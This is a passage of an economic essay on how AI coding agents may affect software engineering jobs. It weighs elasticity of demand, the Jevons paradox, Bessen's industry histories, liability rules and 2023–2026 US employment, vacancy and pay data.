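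AI already does some of the specifying, reviewing and testing that Narayanan and Kapoor assign to people, including the code reviews on the Bun project. In a June 2026 comment on their essay, Willison wrote that AI also helps him with deciding and verifying. The pseudonymous blogger theahura wrote in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that they had yet to hear a reason why AI could not do any given task that a person can, including managing other AIs.

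Defenders of the complexity argument reply that people cannot delegate understanding. Willison wrote that however much help he gets, his value depends on how deeply he understands the problems and the agents' solutions. In *Coding is NOT solved*, the engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) argues that owning a piece of software depends on understanding it. He allows that nobody needs to read the code of trial versions, programs that people make only for themselves, or cyber attacks, in which the risk falls on somebody else.

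Another reply is that people are bad at saying what they want. In *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, the engineer who blogs as fffej recalls asking a colleague to put a case study on the web and getting back the original email as a downloadable file. The post also notes that programming has been much cheaper abroad since the 1990s, yet Western firms did not send all of it there. To write a complete contract for software, a firm would have to solve the problem first, and discussing unclear cases can cost more than the firm saves in salaries. However, an agent is easier to deal with than a distant contractor because it works inside the firm's own code, shows a result within minutes and can ask the difficult questions itself.

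The same blogger recalls a search routine that went out to millions of developers with a bug that nobody noticed for nine years. The story shows how hard it is to verify even a few lines of code. But many human readers missed the bug, so the story is a weak argument for leaving the checking to people.

The case for AI on individual tasks is already strong and getting stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better AI alone will not remove the outer layers depends mainly on accountability, which firms and legislators can assign as they choose.

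### Harder work does not always mean more workers

Complexity could raise the skill that software work demands without raising the number of people who do it. Brooks thought the best designers outperformed average ones by nearly ten to one, and he urged firms to find and train them. Paxton (2026) writes in *What Remains of Software Engineering* that the gap between good and poor engineers has never seemed bigger than now, when AI writes code well. Srinivasa Desikan (2026) writes in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* that the people who benefit from the new tools tend to be senior and from the Global North. Lehman observed that a project can reach a point where extra staff make no visible difference to its output.

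Firms may also need fewer engineers as the work shifts to higher-level decisions. A firm makes thousands of small decisions about its software and only a few large ones, and product managers or executives often make the large ones. If AI takes over the small decisions, human judgement could become more valuable while the number of engineers falls. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison implies this, because one crane operator lifts what many labourers used to carry.

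The best reply is that engineers' understanding is specific to the systems they work on. Narayanan and Kapoor note that most software engineers already work for firms outside the software industry. Each firm has its own systems, rules and history, and even a brilliant engineer at one bank does not know why another bank's card system works as it does. On Naur's account, the number of engineers should depend on the number of separate systems in use, not the amount of code in them. More firms will build their own systems if cheaper software makes it worthwhile, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to respond strongly to the fall in price. The number of jobs therefore depends on demand, not on complexity alone.

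### Software made by accountants and lawyers

Even if demand for software grows, people other than engineers may meet it. Kellogg (2025), in *Normware*, does not think AI is close to automating software engineering, but expects accountants, lawyers and other non-engineers to make their own programs. An accountant knows what a tax report should contain, so engineers would no longer need to make many of the decisions they now make for her.

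Narayanan and Kapoor bet against this. They write that people had the same hope for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and that it never came true because building software still required the judgement to make good decisions and answer for them. Conor Bronsdon (2026), in *Software Engineering is Dead. Long Live Product Engineering*, adds that most people want an app that works and do not want to design and maintain software.

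Some work has already passed from engineers to non-engineers. Brooks observed in 1986 that people were using spreadsheets and simple databases for many jobs that would once have needed a custom COBOL program. He thought that, for many organisations, the most powerful way to increase software productivity was to give such tools to staff who knew nothing about computers. The occupation grew anyway, because the rest of the work grew faster.

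A similar division is likely with AI. An accountant can safely vibe-code a tool that only she uses, which Ewerlöf counts among his exceptions. A bank will be much slower to let a fraud analyst release to every customer a card-freeze feature she built, because vibe-coded software has a poor security record. Kellogg's argument is strongest for the cases in between, the small internal programs that firms used to ask engineers for. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the new work will need software skill, AI skill and knowledge of the field, but they leave open whether today's software engineers will do it.

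### Skills that lose their value

An occupation can also thrive while many of its members do badly. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) uses online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how fast the skills employers ask for change in each occupation. Graduates in fast-changing fields such as computer science start with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it shrinks quickly, by more than half in the first ten years after college according to a 2018 version of the paper. As they gain experience, these graduates also tend to move into occupations that change more slowly.

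Deming and Noray explain this as a race between learning on the job and skills going out of date. Suppose, as a simplification, that a graduate starts with 100 units of useful skill and learns ten more each year. If 5 per cent of her skills become useless every year, she has about 140 units after ten years. If 10 per cent become useless, she still has 100, the same as a new graduate. At 15 per cent she has about 73. Coding agents may have sharply raised the rate at which skills become useless for anyone whose main skill is fluency in a particular programming language.

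A defender of the complexity argument can reply that some skills stay useful longer than others. Knowledge of what customers need, or of why a system was built the way it was, may remain useful for decades, and an engineer gains more of it every year she stays with an employer. But this knowledge is specific to that employer's systems and loses much of its value if she has to leave. Narayanan and Kapoor expect individual engineers' gains and losses to depend on their seniority, location, type of employer and speed of adaptation. In a keynote lecture a month later, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) predicted that the jobs of the future would be radically different and that people would have to adapt a great deal.

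### Who answers for a fault?

Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is that even if AI became reliable enough to work unchecked, societies could choose to keep people accountable through norms, laws and policy, and that liability law and industry regulation already do much of this. That would protect engineers only if they were the people held accountable.

Liability for software faults falls mostly on firms. If a fault in a bank's app lets a thief empty an account, the customer claims against the bank. In most legal systems, employers are liable for mistakes their staff make in the ordinary course of their work, so the engineer responsible for the code seldom pays. The bank can protect itself with careful engineers, automated tests, insurance or a mixture of these, and it has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest combination that works.

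A licence makes a particular person responsible for the work. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must approve the plans for many buildings and bridges, and can lose the licence for careless work. Naur wanted programmers to have a status like that of engineers and lawyers, and for a while American software engineers could apply for an engineering licence. Texas began to license them in 1998. From 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which sets the licensing exams for the states, offered one in software engineering. Only 81 candidates took it in five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019. Employers had little reason to ask for the licence, since the law required one for hardly any software work.

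Canada is stricter about the word "engineer". Alberta's engineering regulator went to court to stop Jobber, a software company, from calling unlicensed staff software engineers. In November 2023 a judge ruled against the regulator and found that these employees were not practising engineering. The province then changed the law to let technology workers use the title. Even if the regulator had won, Jobber could have called the same people developers and carried on much as before.

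The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has wider reach. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim compensation from the manufacturer, without proving negligence, if defective software injures them, damages their property or destroys their private data. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that its updates introduce and for harm caused by its failure to supply security updates. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

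None of these rules requires a human engineer. The directive makes the manufacturer liable whether people or agents wrote and checked the code. This makes faults more expensive, so firms have a reason to check their software more carefully. That favours engineers as long as they check code better than AI does, but if AI became better at it, the same rule would encourage firms to use AI. Crane operators have firmer legal protection because US safety rules require certification to operate most cranes on building sites, whereas anyone may direct a coding agent.

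## When code gets cheaper, are more or fewer engineers needed?

The law reserves hardly any software work for engineers, so their jobs depend on how much more software customers buy as AI makes it cheaper to produce. In the simplest case, whether employment rises or falls depends only on the elasticity of demand. In practice, it also depends on how far the price falls and whether people or machines make the extra software.

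### Half the hours for each program

Suppose that 100 engineers write all the software a group of customers buys, and that AI cuts the human hours needed for each program to a fraction *f* of the old number. Suppose also that engineers' time is the only cost and that competition makes sellers pass on the whole saving, so the price falls to the same fraction *f*. If the elasticity of demand is *e* at every price, customers now buy *f*^(−*e*) times as much software. Each program needs only *f* times as many hours, so employment becomes

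*f* × *f*^(−*e*) = *f*^(1−*e*)

times its old level.

If AI halves the hours, *f* is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 41 per cent more software, and employment falls from 100 engineers to 71. With an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as much, and employment stays at 100. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much, and employment rises to 141.

Whether the number of engineers rises or falls depends only on whether the elasticity of demand is above or below one, while the power of the tool affects the size of the change. If AI cut the hours needed for a given amount of software by nine-tenths, the 100 engineers would become 32 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 316 at an elasticity of 1.5. The economist James Bessen (2019) derives the same result in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* and uses it to dispute the common belief that faster technical change must destroy more jobs.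 When demand is elastic enough and people still do part of the work, faster technical change adds jobs more quickly.

Another economist, Alex Imas, describes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. Each worker then becomes able to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the firm fires nine of the workers.

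### The Jevons paradox

Economists call the case in which demand is elastic the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as engines got more energy out of each tonne. More efficient engines made it worthwhile to use steam power for many new purposes. Writers have since applied the paradox to water, refrigeration and office jobs, according to The Common Reader's *The Economic Paradox That (We Hope!) Might Save Us All*.

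Willison (2024) applied it to software engineers. He suggested that cheaper code might increase demand for custom software so much that employers would want more engineers, because each one could do more and would be easier to justify hiring.

The paradox has not held in every occupation. Fortune (2026) points out that cash machines did not increase the employment of bank tellers in the long run, and that accounting software destroyed bookkeeping jobs while the wider accounting industry grew. A lower price helps workers only if it brings in customers whom nobody was serving before. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that software has many such customers, and that firms will ask less often whether a program is technically possible and more often which additional uses now justify its cost. But it treats how strongly demand will respond as an open empirical question.

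### When the price falls less than the hours

The formula assumes that the price falls in proportion to the hours. Software has other costs, such as servers, sales staff and the AI itself, which do not shrink when engineers work faster. If the price falls to a fraction *p* of its old level, employment is multiplied by *f* × *p*^(−*e*).

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the cost of heavy AI use at $500 to $2,000 a month for each developer. At the top of that range, AI adds $24,000 a year to the median US developer's pay of $135,980. If each engineer produces twice as much, the cost of a program falls by 41 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if AI were free. The paper also counts the time people spend writing specifications, checking AI's suggestions and repairing its mistakes. Those are human hours, so they belong in *f*, and leaving them out would overstate AI's saving.

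The table shows how many engineers customers would need for every 100 before, if AI halves the hours for each program.

| What happens to the price | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1 | *e* = 1.5 | *e* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half, in step with the hours | 71 | 100 | 141 | 283 |
| Falls by 41%, because of a $24,000 AI bill | 65 | 85 | 111 | 188 |
| Falls by 25%, because engineers' pay was only half the price | 58 | 67 | 77 | 103 |

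In the last row, an elasticity of 1.5 is no longer enough to prevent job losses. Keeping employment level would take an elasticity of about 2.4. An elasticity above one is therefore enough only when engineers' time makes up nearly the whole price, though most popular accounts of the Jevons paradox treat it as sufficient.

Sellers may also keep the saving as profit. If a company that sells software to banks faces little competition and doesn't cut its price, its customers have no reason to buy more, and it needs half as many engineers for the same sales. Prices probably follow costs more closely in contract work, where customers pay mainly for labour and can compare bids. Contract work is a large part of the market. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) find that about 40 per cent of coders, meaning workers in programming-intensive occupations, are in the industry that includes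 software contractors.

### Cloth, steel and cars

Demand can also change from elastic to inelastic as a product gets cheaper. Bessen uses this to explain why employment in American textile mills, steelworks and car factories grew for decades while machines were replacing labour, and then collapsed.

Bessen's explanation is that people have many uses for a product and value some more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal to its buyer, and curtains are worth less. While cloth is expensive, people buy it only for the most valuable uses, and each fall in price adds many more uses. Once it is cheap enough for almost every use, a further fall adds few. He proves that the elasticity of demand is above one at high prices and below one at low prices for several common distributions of these values, including the bell-shaped normal distribution.

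Software could follow the same course. Suppose that a bank has 100 possible software projects, with values spread evenly from $10,000 to $1 million, and pays for every project worth at least what it costs. All the projects cost the same, the only cost is engineers' time, and an engineer costs $200,000 a year.

| Cost of each project | Projects the bank pays for (about) | Total spending | Engineers employed for a year | Elasticity of demand |
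|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | 20 | $16 million | 80 | 4 |
| $500,000 | 50 | $25 million | 125 | 1 |
| $200,000 | 80 | $16 million | 80 | 0.25 |
| $100,000 | 90 | $9 million | 45 | 0.11 |

The first fall in cost creates 45 jobs, which the next fall eliminates. The bank keeps buying more software, but it runs out of valuable projects that were previously too expensive.

Bessen's estimates for the three industries follow this pattern. The elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed roughly three times as many workers. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers in mills that wove cotton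 and synthetic cloth fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000. In steel it fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000.

Bessen says these elasticities are rough, and he chose a particular spread of values to calculate them. His model closely fits the quantities people bought, but foreign competition pushed employment below his estimates in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982. Even so, the rise and fall in employment lasted far longer than any trade shock, and textiles added jobs for over a century before demand was satisfied.

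Farming shows that an industry can miss the phase in which employment rises as productivity grows. From the mid-nineteenth century to the first decade of the twentieth, output per worker in American corn, oats and wheat farming rose by 2.3 to 2.6 per cent a year, not far behind the 3 per cent in cotton and steel. The mills and steelworks hired rapidly, but agriculture's share of employment fell. People who already have enough to eat do not eat much more when grain gets cheaper, and as they grow richer they spend a smaller share of their income on food.

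### How strongly do software buyers respond?

There seems to be no good estimate of the elasticity of demand for software as a whole. Crane and Soto describe both an elastic and an inelastic case for coders and conclude that "Ex ante it is not clear which world we live in". They think an elastic response is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

The longest record comes from Bessen's *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), which measures US software output per developer, adjusted for price changes. Output per developer grew 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, while total output grew about 9.3 per cent a year. Developers became two and a half times as productive between 2003 and 2025, yet employers hired more of them. Bessen therefore finds it hard to see why a 50 per cent productivity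 gain from AI should cut jobs.

Dividing the 9.3 per cent annual growth in purchases by the 3.9 per cent annual fall in price gives an elasticity of about 2.4, but this is right only if lower prices were the sole reason people bought more software. Incomes also rose over those years, and people acquired smartphones and fast internet connections. If these changes would have raised purchases by 6 per cent a year at constant prices, the fall in price explains only the remaining 3.3 points, and the elasticity is about 0.85. The data are therefore consistent with an elasticity either above or below one.

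The effect on jobs also depends on how quickly AI raises productivity. At 9.3 per cent a year, software output takes between four and five years to grow by half. If AI made engineers 50 per cent more productive within a year and sales growth did not speed up, firms would have too many engineers for several years, even if demand eventually caught up. Bessen's reassurance is strongest if AI spreads about as slowly as earlier tools did.

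Anthropic (2025) measured something close to the elasticity by comparing the tasks that businesses' own programs send to its AI model, Claude. Among otherwise similar tasks, those that cost 1 per cent more had 0.29 per cent less use, so a 10 per cent cut in cost would raise use by only about 3 per cent. Anthropic calls the result preliminary. The study also compares different tasks at one time rather than observing how customers respond to a price cut, and it covers demand for AI, not for finished software.

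Changes in the price and use of AI have matched more closely over time. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that AI models read and write) as it did two years earlier. Prices fell almost as fast, so cheaper AI did not by itself raise revenue much. That looks like a price elasticity of about one, but AI also improved a great deal over those years, which would have increased its use at any price. The response to price alone was probably weaker.

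Lu, Thompson and Tu, in *Computers and Packaged Software*, estimated how US spending on packaged, or ready-made, software responded to income between 1992 and 2003. They found that it was a luxury for households but a necessity for private firms, which bought most of it. Spending on a necessity rises with income, but less than proportionally. Their work does not settle how demand responds to price, and it excludes the custom software that much of the occupation produces.

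The best reason to expect strong demand from businesses is that software can replace other workers. *Is software eating the world* (Aum and Shin) uses data on Korean firms to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.6 between software and labour, against 0.6 between equipment and labour. Firms can therefore replace staff with software fairly easily when software gets cheaper, whereas new equipment mostly needs people to work with it. This makes businesses' demand for software more elastic, and some of the engineers' gain would come from work lost by clerks and other office staff.

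The consultants Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, also expect demand for software to grow as it gets cheaper, because firms in every industry have a persistent backlog of digital products and features they want to build. They expect adopting AI to create a good deal of engineering work as well. They contrast software with call centres, where the number of customers largely determines the number of calls.

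Elasticity probably varies a lot across the software market. Consumer apps may be close to the bottom of Bessen's curve, since use of new apps has not risen with the number of releases. Custom software is more like cloth in 1810, because it costs far more than most small firms can pay. But Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, questions whether price is what limits demand for software. A restaurant that gets its booking system for free still needs someone to decide what it should do and to maintain it.

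### Programming before AI

Programmers have been automating parts of their own work since the 1950s. At first they wrote individual machine instructions. Compilers then let them use more readable languages, and IBM's FORTRAN, released in 1957, cut the number of statements in a typical program by a factor of about 20. COBOL followed in about 1960, with English-like wording that managers were supposed to be able to read. In 1974 IBM researchers introduced the language that became SQL, so that occasional users as well as professional programmers could query a database.

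In the 1980s software companies sold CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools, which turned diagrams of a system into code. By then the technology writer James Martin had published *Application Development Without Programmers*. The tools mostly disappointed their buyers, partly because drawing a diagram that was exact enough was nearly as hard as writing the program.

Offshoring threatened American programmers differently, by cutting the price of each hour of work rather than the number of hours. The National Academies' symposium report *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S Economy* (2006) records one speaker's warning that refusing visas to talented foreign developers would send other jobs abroad as well. Work with a written specification is the easiest to send overseas, and for years BLS cited cheaper programmers abroad as a reason to expect fewer programming jobs in the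 United States.

The BLS survey of employers counted about 530,000 computer programmers in 2000 and about 130,000 in 2022, while the number of software developers, whom BLS called software engineers in 2000, rose from about 640,000 to about 1.5 million. Changes of job title explain part of this shift. But even if all 400,000 lost programming jobs had become developer jobs, they would make up less than half of the 900,000 jobs that developers gained. Together, the two occupations grew by about half a million jobs.

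The gap is smaller in the household survey that Crane and Soto use, where programmers made up 0.29 per cent of US employment in 2022 and developers 1.37 per cent. Respondents describe their own jobs, and many may still call themselves programmers when their employers do not.

Imas argues that the two occupations fared differently because a job with few tasks is easier to eliminate, and firms have more reason to try. If a firm spends $10 million to automate the last task in a job, it saves the whole wage, but if 19 other tasks remain, it still has to employ someone to do them. Programmers mostly had one main task and developers had several, so a tool that sped up coding left developers with plenty to do.

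This history is good evidence that cheaper programming need not shrink the occupation, but weaker evidence that it made the occupation grow, because computers were also getting cheaper. The National Academies report cites hardware experts who predicted price falls of 20 to 50 per cent across the board for at least five more years. According to the report, such falls would make new ways of doing business affordable. Each cheaper generation of machines needed software, whatever the software cost. Earlier tools also could not take a task from description to tested code, so the work left to developers was safer then than it is now.

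### Displacement and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, gives a more general account of why occupations survive automation. It treats production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm gives to people or machines. Automation moves some tasks to machines, which the paper calls the displacement effect, and this reduces the share of spending that goes to workers. Automation also lowers costs, which can raise output and so increase demand for people in the remaining tasks. New tasks also appear in which people have the advantage, and these bring workers back into production.

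Suppose a bank spends $10 million a year on software, $8 million of it on people. AI then takes over enough tasks to cut people's share from 80 to 50 per cent. If total spending stays the same, the bank pays people only $5 million. It would have to spend $16 million to keep their pay at $8 million. If new tasks, such as directing agents and investigating their failures, raise people's share to 60 per cent, $13.3 million would be enough to do that.

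In this account, the effect on jobs depends heavily on how much cheaper production becomes. Acemoglu and Restrepo describe "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to use instead of people but save little money. These displace workers without lowering prices much, as in the bottom row of the earlier price table. A coding agent that costs nearly as much as the engineer it replaces would be worse for employment than one that costs almost nothing, as long as people still do some of the work.

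Software has gained many new tasks over the years. Cloud computing, for example, removed much of the work of installing servers in a firm's own building and created the work of configuring rented ones. But new tasks may not appear as fast as old ones disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment in the United States had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because automation had displaced workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly and productivity rose less. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* uses their model to predict that AI will take over routine, clearly specified coding and make architectural judgement more valuable. AI agents may also learn to do the new tasks, which was hardly a risk with compilers.

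### When computing meets the extra demand

The strongest argument for substitution is that people will want much more software, but engineers won't be the ones who build it. In *Jevons Inversion*, the blogger davidsj observes that the optimistic version of the Jevons paradox assumes the same people keep doing the work. In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, Schmidt (2026) expects the largest new wave of software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers, who never employed developers and never will. He adds that companies lack good ideas more than they lack developers, and that each freelancer can now do the work of several.

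The basic formula leaves out this possibility because it uses the same number of hours for every program. In the earlier case, AI halves the hours, the price halves, and customers, with an elasticity of 1.5, buy 2.83 times as much software. If the additional 1.83 units take half the original hours per unit, as the original software now does, employment rises from 100 engineers to 141. If they take only a tenth, because AI makes them almost unaided, employment falls to 68 (0.5 + 1.83 × 0.1 = 0.68). The extra software would have to take about 27 per cent of the original hours per unit to keep all 100 engineers.

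The extra software will probably need fewer hours of work per program. It consists of programs that nobody thought worth paying for at the old price, so many of them will be small or will do little harm if they fail. A teacher's seating-plan generator, for example, will not need much checking.

The simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) also lets AI workers compete with people for jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although the simple formula would give more jobs at that elasticity. More of the rise came from firms not hiring than from dismissals. With an elasticity of 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points, and with 8 by 0.3. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case, but at high elasticities it mostly filled new positions and people kept theirs. Because the firms are simulated, these results show how the mechanism could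 work, not how likely it is. The elasticity needed for people to keep their jobs is far higher than one, and higher than most of Bessen's estimates even for the early years of his industries.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the average request from a coding agent rose from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price of AI of a given quality fell. This may be the Jevons paradox, with computing in place of coal. The paper could not establish how much of the rise was due to price, because developers also give harder tasks to more capable models. Either way, cheaper AI lets a firm increase output without another engineer, by having its agents make more attempts, run more tests and review one another's code.

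Bessen answers that people still have to design new products and check that software works as intended, so more products mean more work for them. The GitHub data support him for now, since code rose enormously but releases only modestly, and something other than code was holding releases back. Emerson and colleagues also think that engineers will keep control of the whole outcome with today's AI, but they leave open whether newer models will master system design, quality checks and integration. If newer models do, the consultants expect fewer senior engineers to produce considerably more software.

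The formula gives an absurd result at that point. With an elasticity above one, it implies that employment grows without limit as *f* approaches zero, yet at *f* = 0 software needs no human hours, so firms need no engineers however much software they sell. Bessen (2019) accepts that demand stops mattering to an occupation once machines replace its members completely, but he found that this had been very rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010. He limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because markets might become saturated and partly because AI might by then be able to replace many more occupations outright.

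## What has happened to software jobs, vacancies and pay since 2023?

We don't know the elasticity of demand for software well enough to predict whether cheaper code will create or destroy jobs. But engineers have worked with AI for about four years, and there are records of their employment, hiring and pay over that time. In the United States, these records come from several sources that sometimes conflict. BLS surveys employers about their workers and pay. The government also surveys households about their own jobs. Private companies count job advertisements and track people's moves between employers.

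### Employment

The number of software developers grew by about 2 per cent between May 2023 and May 2025, while the number of programmers fell by almost a quarter. The table gives the employer survey estimates that BLS publishes each year in *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey*.

| Category | May 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change over two years (%) |
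|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,656,880 | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +1.9 |
| Computer programmers | 120,370 | 109,870 | 92,230 | −23.4 |
| Testers | 203,040 | 199,800 | 186,740 | −8.0 |
| Web developers | 85,350 | 78,860 | 70,190 | −17.8 |
| Web and interface designers | 111,060 | 111,400 | 113,330 | +2.0 |
| All five | 2,176,710 | 2,154,370 | 2,150,380 | −1.2 |

BLS estimated that there were 1,534,790 developers in May 2022. Their number rose by 8 per cent over the next year, then by about 1 per cent a year over the following two. The small dip in 2024 means little, because the sampling error in the 2022 estimate was about 0.4 per cent, or roughly 6,000 people. Programmers, testers and web developers together lost 59,600 jobs over those last two years, nearly twice as many as developers gained.

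Some programmers may have changed job titles rather than lost their jobs. BLS staff assign each worker to a category based on the title and duties the employer reports, according to BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a programmer whose title changes can be counted as a developer. Adding the two categories together avoids this problem. The combined total hardly changed, from 1,777,250 in May 2023 to 1,780,120 in May 2025.

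Work may also have moved to neighbouring occupations. The number of data scientists, who analyse data and build statistical models, rose 36 per cent over the same two years, from 192,710 to 262,440. BLS does not track individuals, so we cannot tell from its figures whether any of the new data scientists used to be programmers.

Developers are also less likely than before to work for contractors. In May 2022 about 526,000 developers, or 34 per cent, worked in computer systems design and related services, the industry that includes software contractors. By 2025 the number was roughly 500,000, or 29 per cent, according to BLS, while the number in all other industries had grown by nearly a fifth. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures include some self-employed people. Firms may be bringing software work in-house because AI lets their own small teams do work they used to buy, but contractors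 may equally have moved jobs abroad.

BLS does not encourage people to use the employer survey to track changes over time. The May 2025 estimate combines six rounds of responses, the oldest from November 2022, and the average response dates from February 2024. Only the last round came after Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. BLS updates each industry's total employment, but it assumes that the mix of occupations within the industry changes slowly. If every employer had replaced 12 per cent of its developers with other staff early in 2025, only the last round would have recorded the change, and the May 2025 estimate would have fallen by about 2 per cent. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence about the years of autocomplete and chatbots, but poor evidence about coding agents.

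### Are there fewer programmers than at any time since 1980?

In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that employment of programmers in the US had fallen to its lowest level since 1980. Fortune covered the report in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted* (Rogelberg, 2025). The figures came from the household survey and covered only programmers. The 12-month average of their number had fallen by 27.5 per cent since about 2023.

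FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, has annual figures from the same survey for programmers who work full time for an employer. The series, *Employed full time*, begins in 2000, so it cannot be used to check the comparison with 1980, but it does confirm a steep fall, from 689,000 in 2000 to 422,000 in 2022 and 325,000 in 2024. The number rose to 352,000 in 2025, 8 per cent more than the year before but still 17 per cent below 2022. The headline fairly described the low point but is now out of date.

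The comparison with 1980 also exaggerates the decline. Official statistics then had no separate category for software engineers or developers, so "programmer" covered many people who would now count as developers. The technology news site Slashdot put the recent fall among developers at only 0.3 per cent.

In 2025 the household survey, which relies on people's own job descriptions, counted nearly four times as many programmers as the employer survey. Between 2024 and 2025 the number rose by 8 per cent in the household survey and fell by 16 per cent in the employer survey. The employer survey is slow to reflect changes, so part of its 2025 decline may have happened earlier. The household survey samples few programmers, so its figures can change sharply from year to year. It is therefore unclear whether programming jobs have begun to recover.

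Crane and Soto's wider group of coders, about 3.7 per cent of American workers, is less sensitive to job titles. Employment in this group has kept growing, but at a little over half its earlier rate. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* uses "programmer" for the whole group.

### Advertised vacancies

Vacancies usually change before employment does, because a firm can stop advertising at once but takes much longer to shrink its staff. The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of software development postings in the United States, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. The index more than doubled in the hiring boom after the pandemic began, peaked in the first half of 2022, and then fell for about three years.

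Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that software postings rose by almost 15 per cent from late February 2025 to the middle of 2026. Postings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent over the same period, so software's share of all postings grew by nearly a quarter. Software postings were still about 27.5 per cent below their February 2020 level, although postings for all jobs had returned to their level of that month.

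These percentages imply that the index rose from about 63 in February 2025 to about 72.5 in mid-2026. It had peaked above 200, so the rebound recovered less than a tenth of the loss. The rebound may also have slowed. The index was at 71 at the end of February 2026, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, so it rose about eight points in the first year and only about one and a half in the next three or four months.

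Indeed Hiring Lab measures the rebound from February 2025 because Claude Code came out then, though it does not claim that coding agents caused the rebound. That month was also close to the bottom of the slump, which makes the rise look as large as possible, while a comparison with 2022 makes it look tiny. February 2020 is probably the fairest baseline because it came before both the boom and the slump.

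The index also counts advertisements rather than jobs. A firm can place one advertisement for ten jobs, or leave one up for a job it never fills, and people who find work through a former colleague may never see an advertisement. Indeed adjusts for the seasons using patterns from 2017 to 2019. It recalculated the whole history of the index when it changed its method in December 2022, so figures in older articles may not match the current ones.

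### Openings and hires at technology companies

More recent figures suggest that the recovery has stopped, at least at technology companies. In *State of the tech job market*, published in November 2026, the newsletter writer Lenny Rachitsky (2026) combined two private datasets. One, from TrueUp, counts job openings worldwide at more than 9,000 technology companies. The other, from Live Data Technologies, tracks the job changes of 124 million professionals, and Rachitsky used its US hiring figures.

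Engineering openings grew by 29 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025, but by only 2.5 per cent in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March. Rachitsky concluded that demand for engineers had stalled for the first time since he began these reports.

TrueUp's strong growth in 2024 is hard to reconcile with Indeed's index, which had not yet begun to recover. The two sources cover different employers, and technology companies may have started advertising again while employers in other industries held back. TrueUp also counts openings outside the United States.

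Hiring has been much weaker than the openings suggest. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired at the peak in 2022, and hiring has fallen every year since. Employment can stay level while hiring halves, because many new hires replace people who have left, and fewer people resign when jobs are scarce.

Since January 2024 engineering openings have risen by 44 per cent and hires have fallen by 17 per cent. If both figures covered the same firms and every opening led to a hire, the average opening would now take about 1.7 times as long to fill (1.44 / 0.83). Rachitsky infers that companies find it harder to hire great engineers. But they may also be hiring less urgently, or advertising for a narrower set of skills. Some of the new openings may be in other countries, and a count of American hires would not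 include the people who fill them.

Openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, have grown by 56 per cent since the start of 2023, against 43 per cent for engineers. Product management is also the only one of the five main roles in product development whose share of hiring has grown, from 16 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent. These figures support the argument that deciding what to build becomes more valuable as code becomes cheaper to produce. They also suggest that firms do not necessarily give that work to engineers.

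Openings for recruiters at technology companies have risen by nearly 300 per cent since mid-2023. Rachitsky takes some hope from this because firms tend to hire recruiters before they expand. But he also found that most of the growth in technology jobs is now outside software, so the recruiters may be looking for other kinds of staff.

### Pay after inflation

Before adjusting for inflation, developers' median pay rose from $132,270 in May 2023 to $133,080 in May 2024 and $135,980 in May 2025. That is an increase of 2.8 per cent over two years, while prices rose by 5.7 per cent, according to the consumer price index as tabulated by the Idaho Department of Labor (2026).

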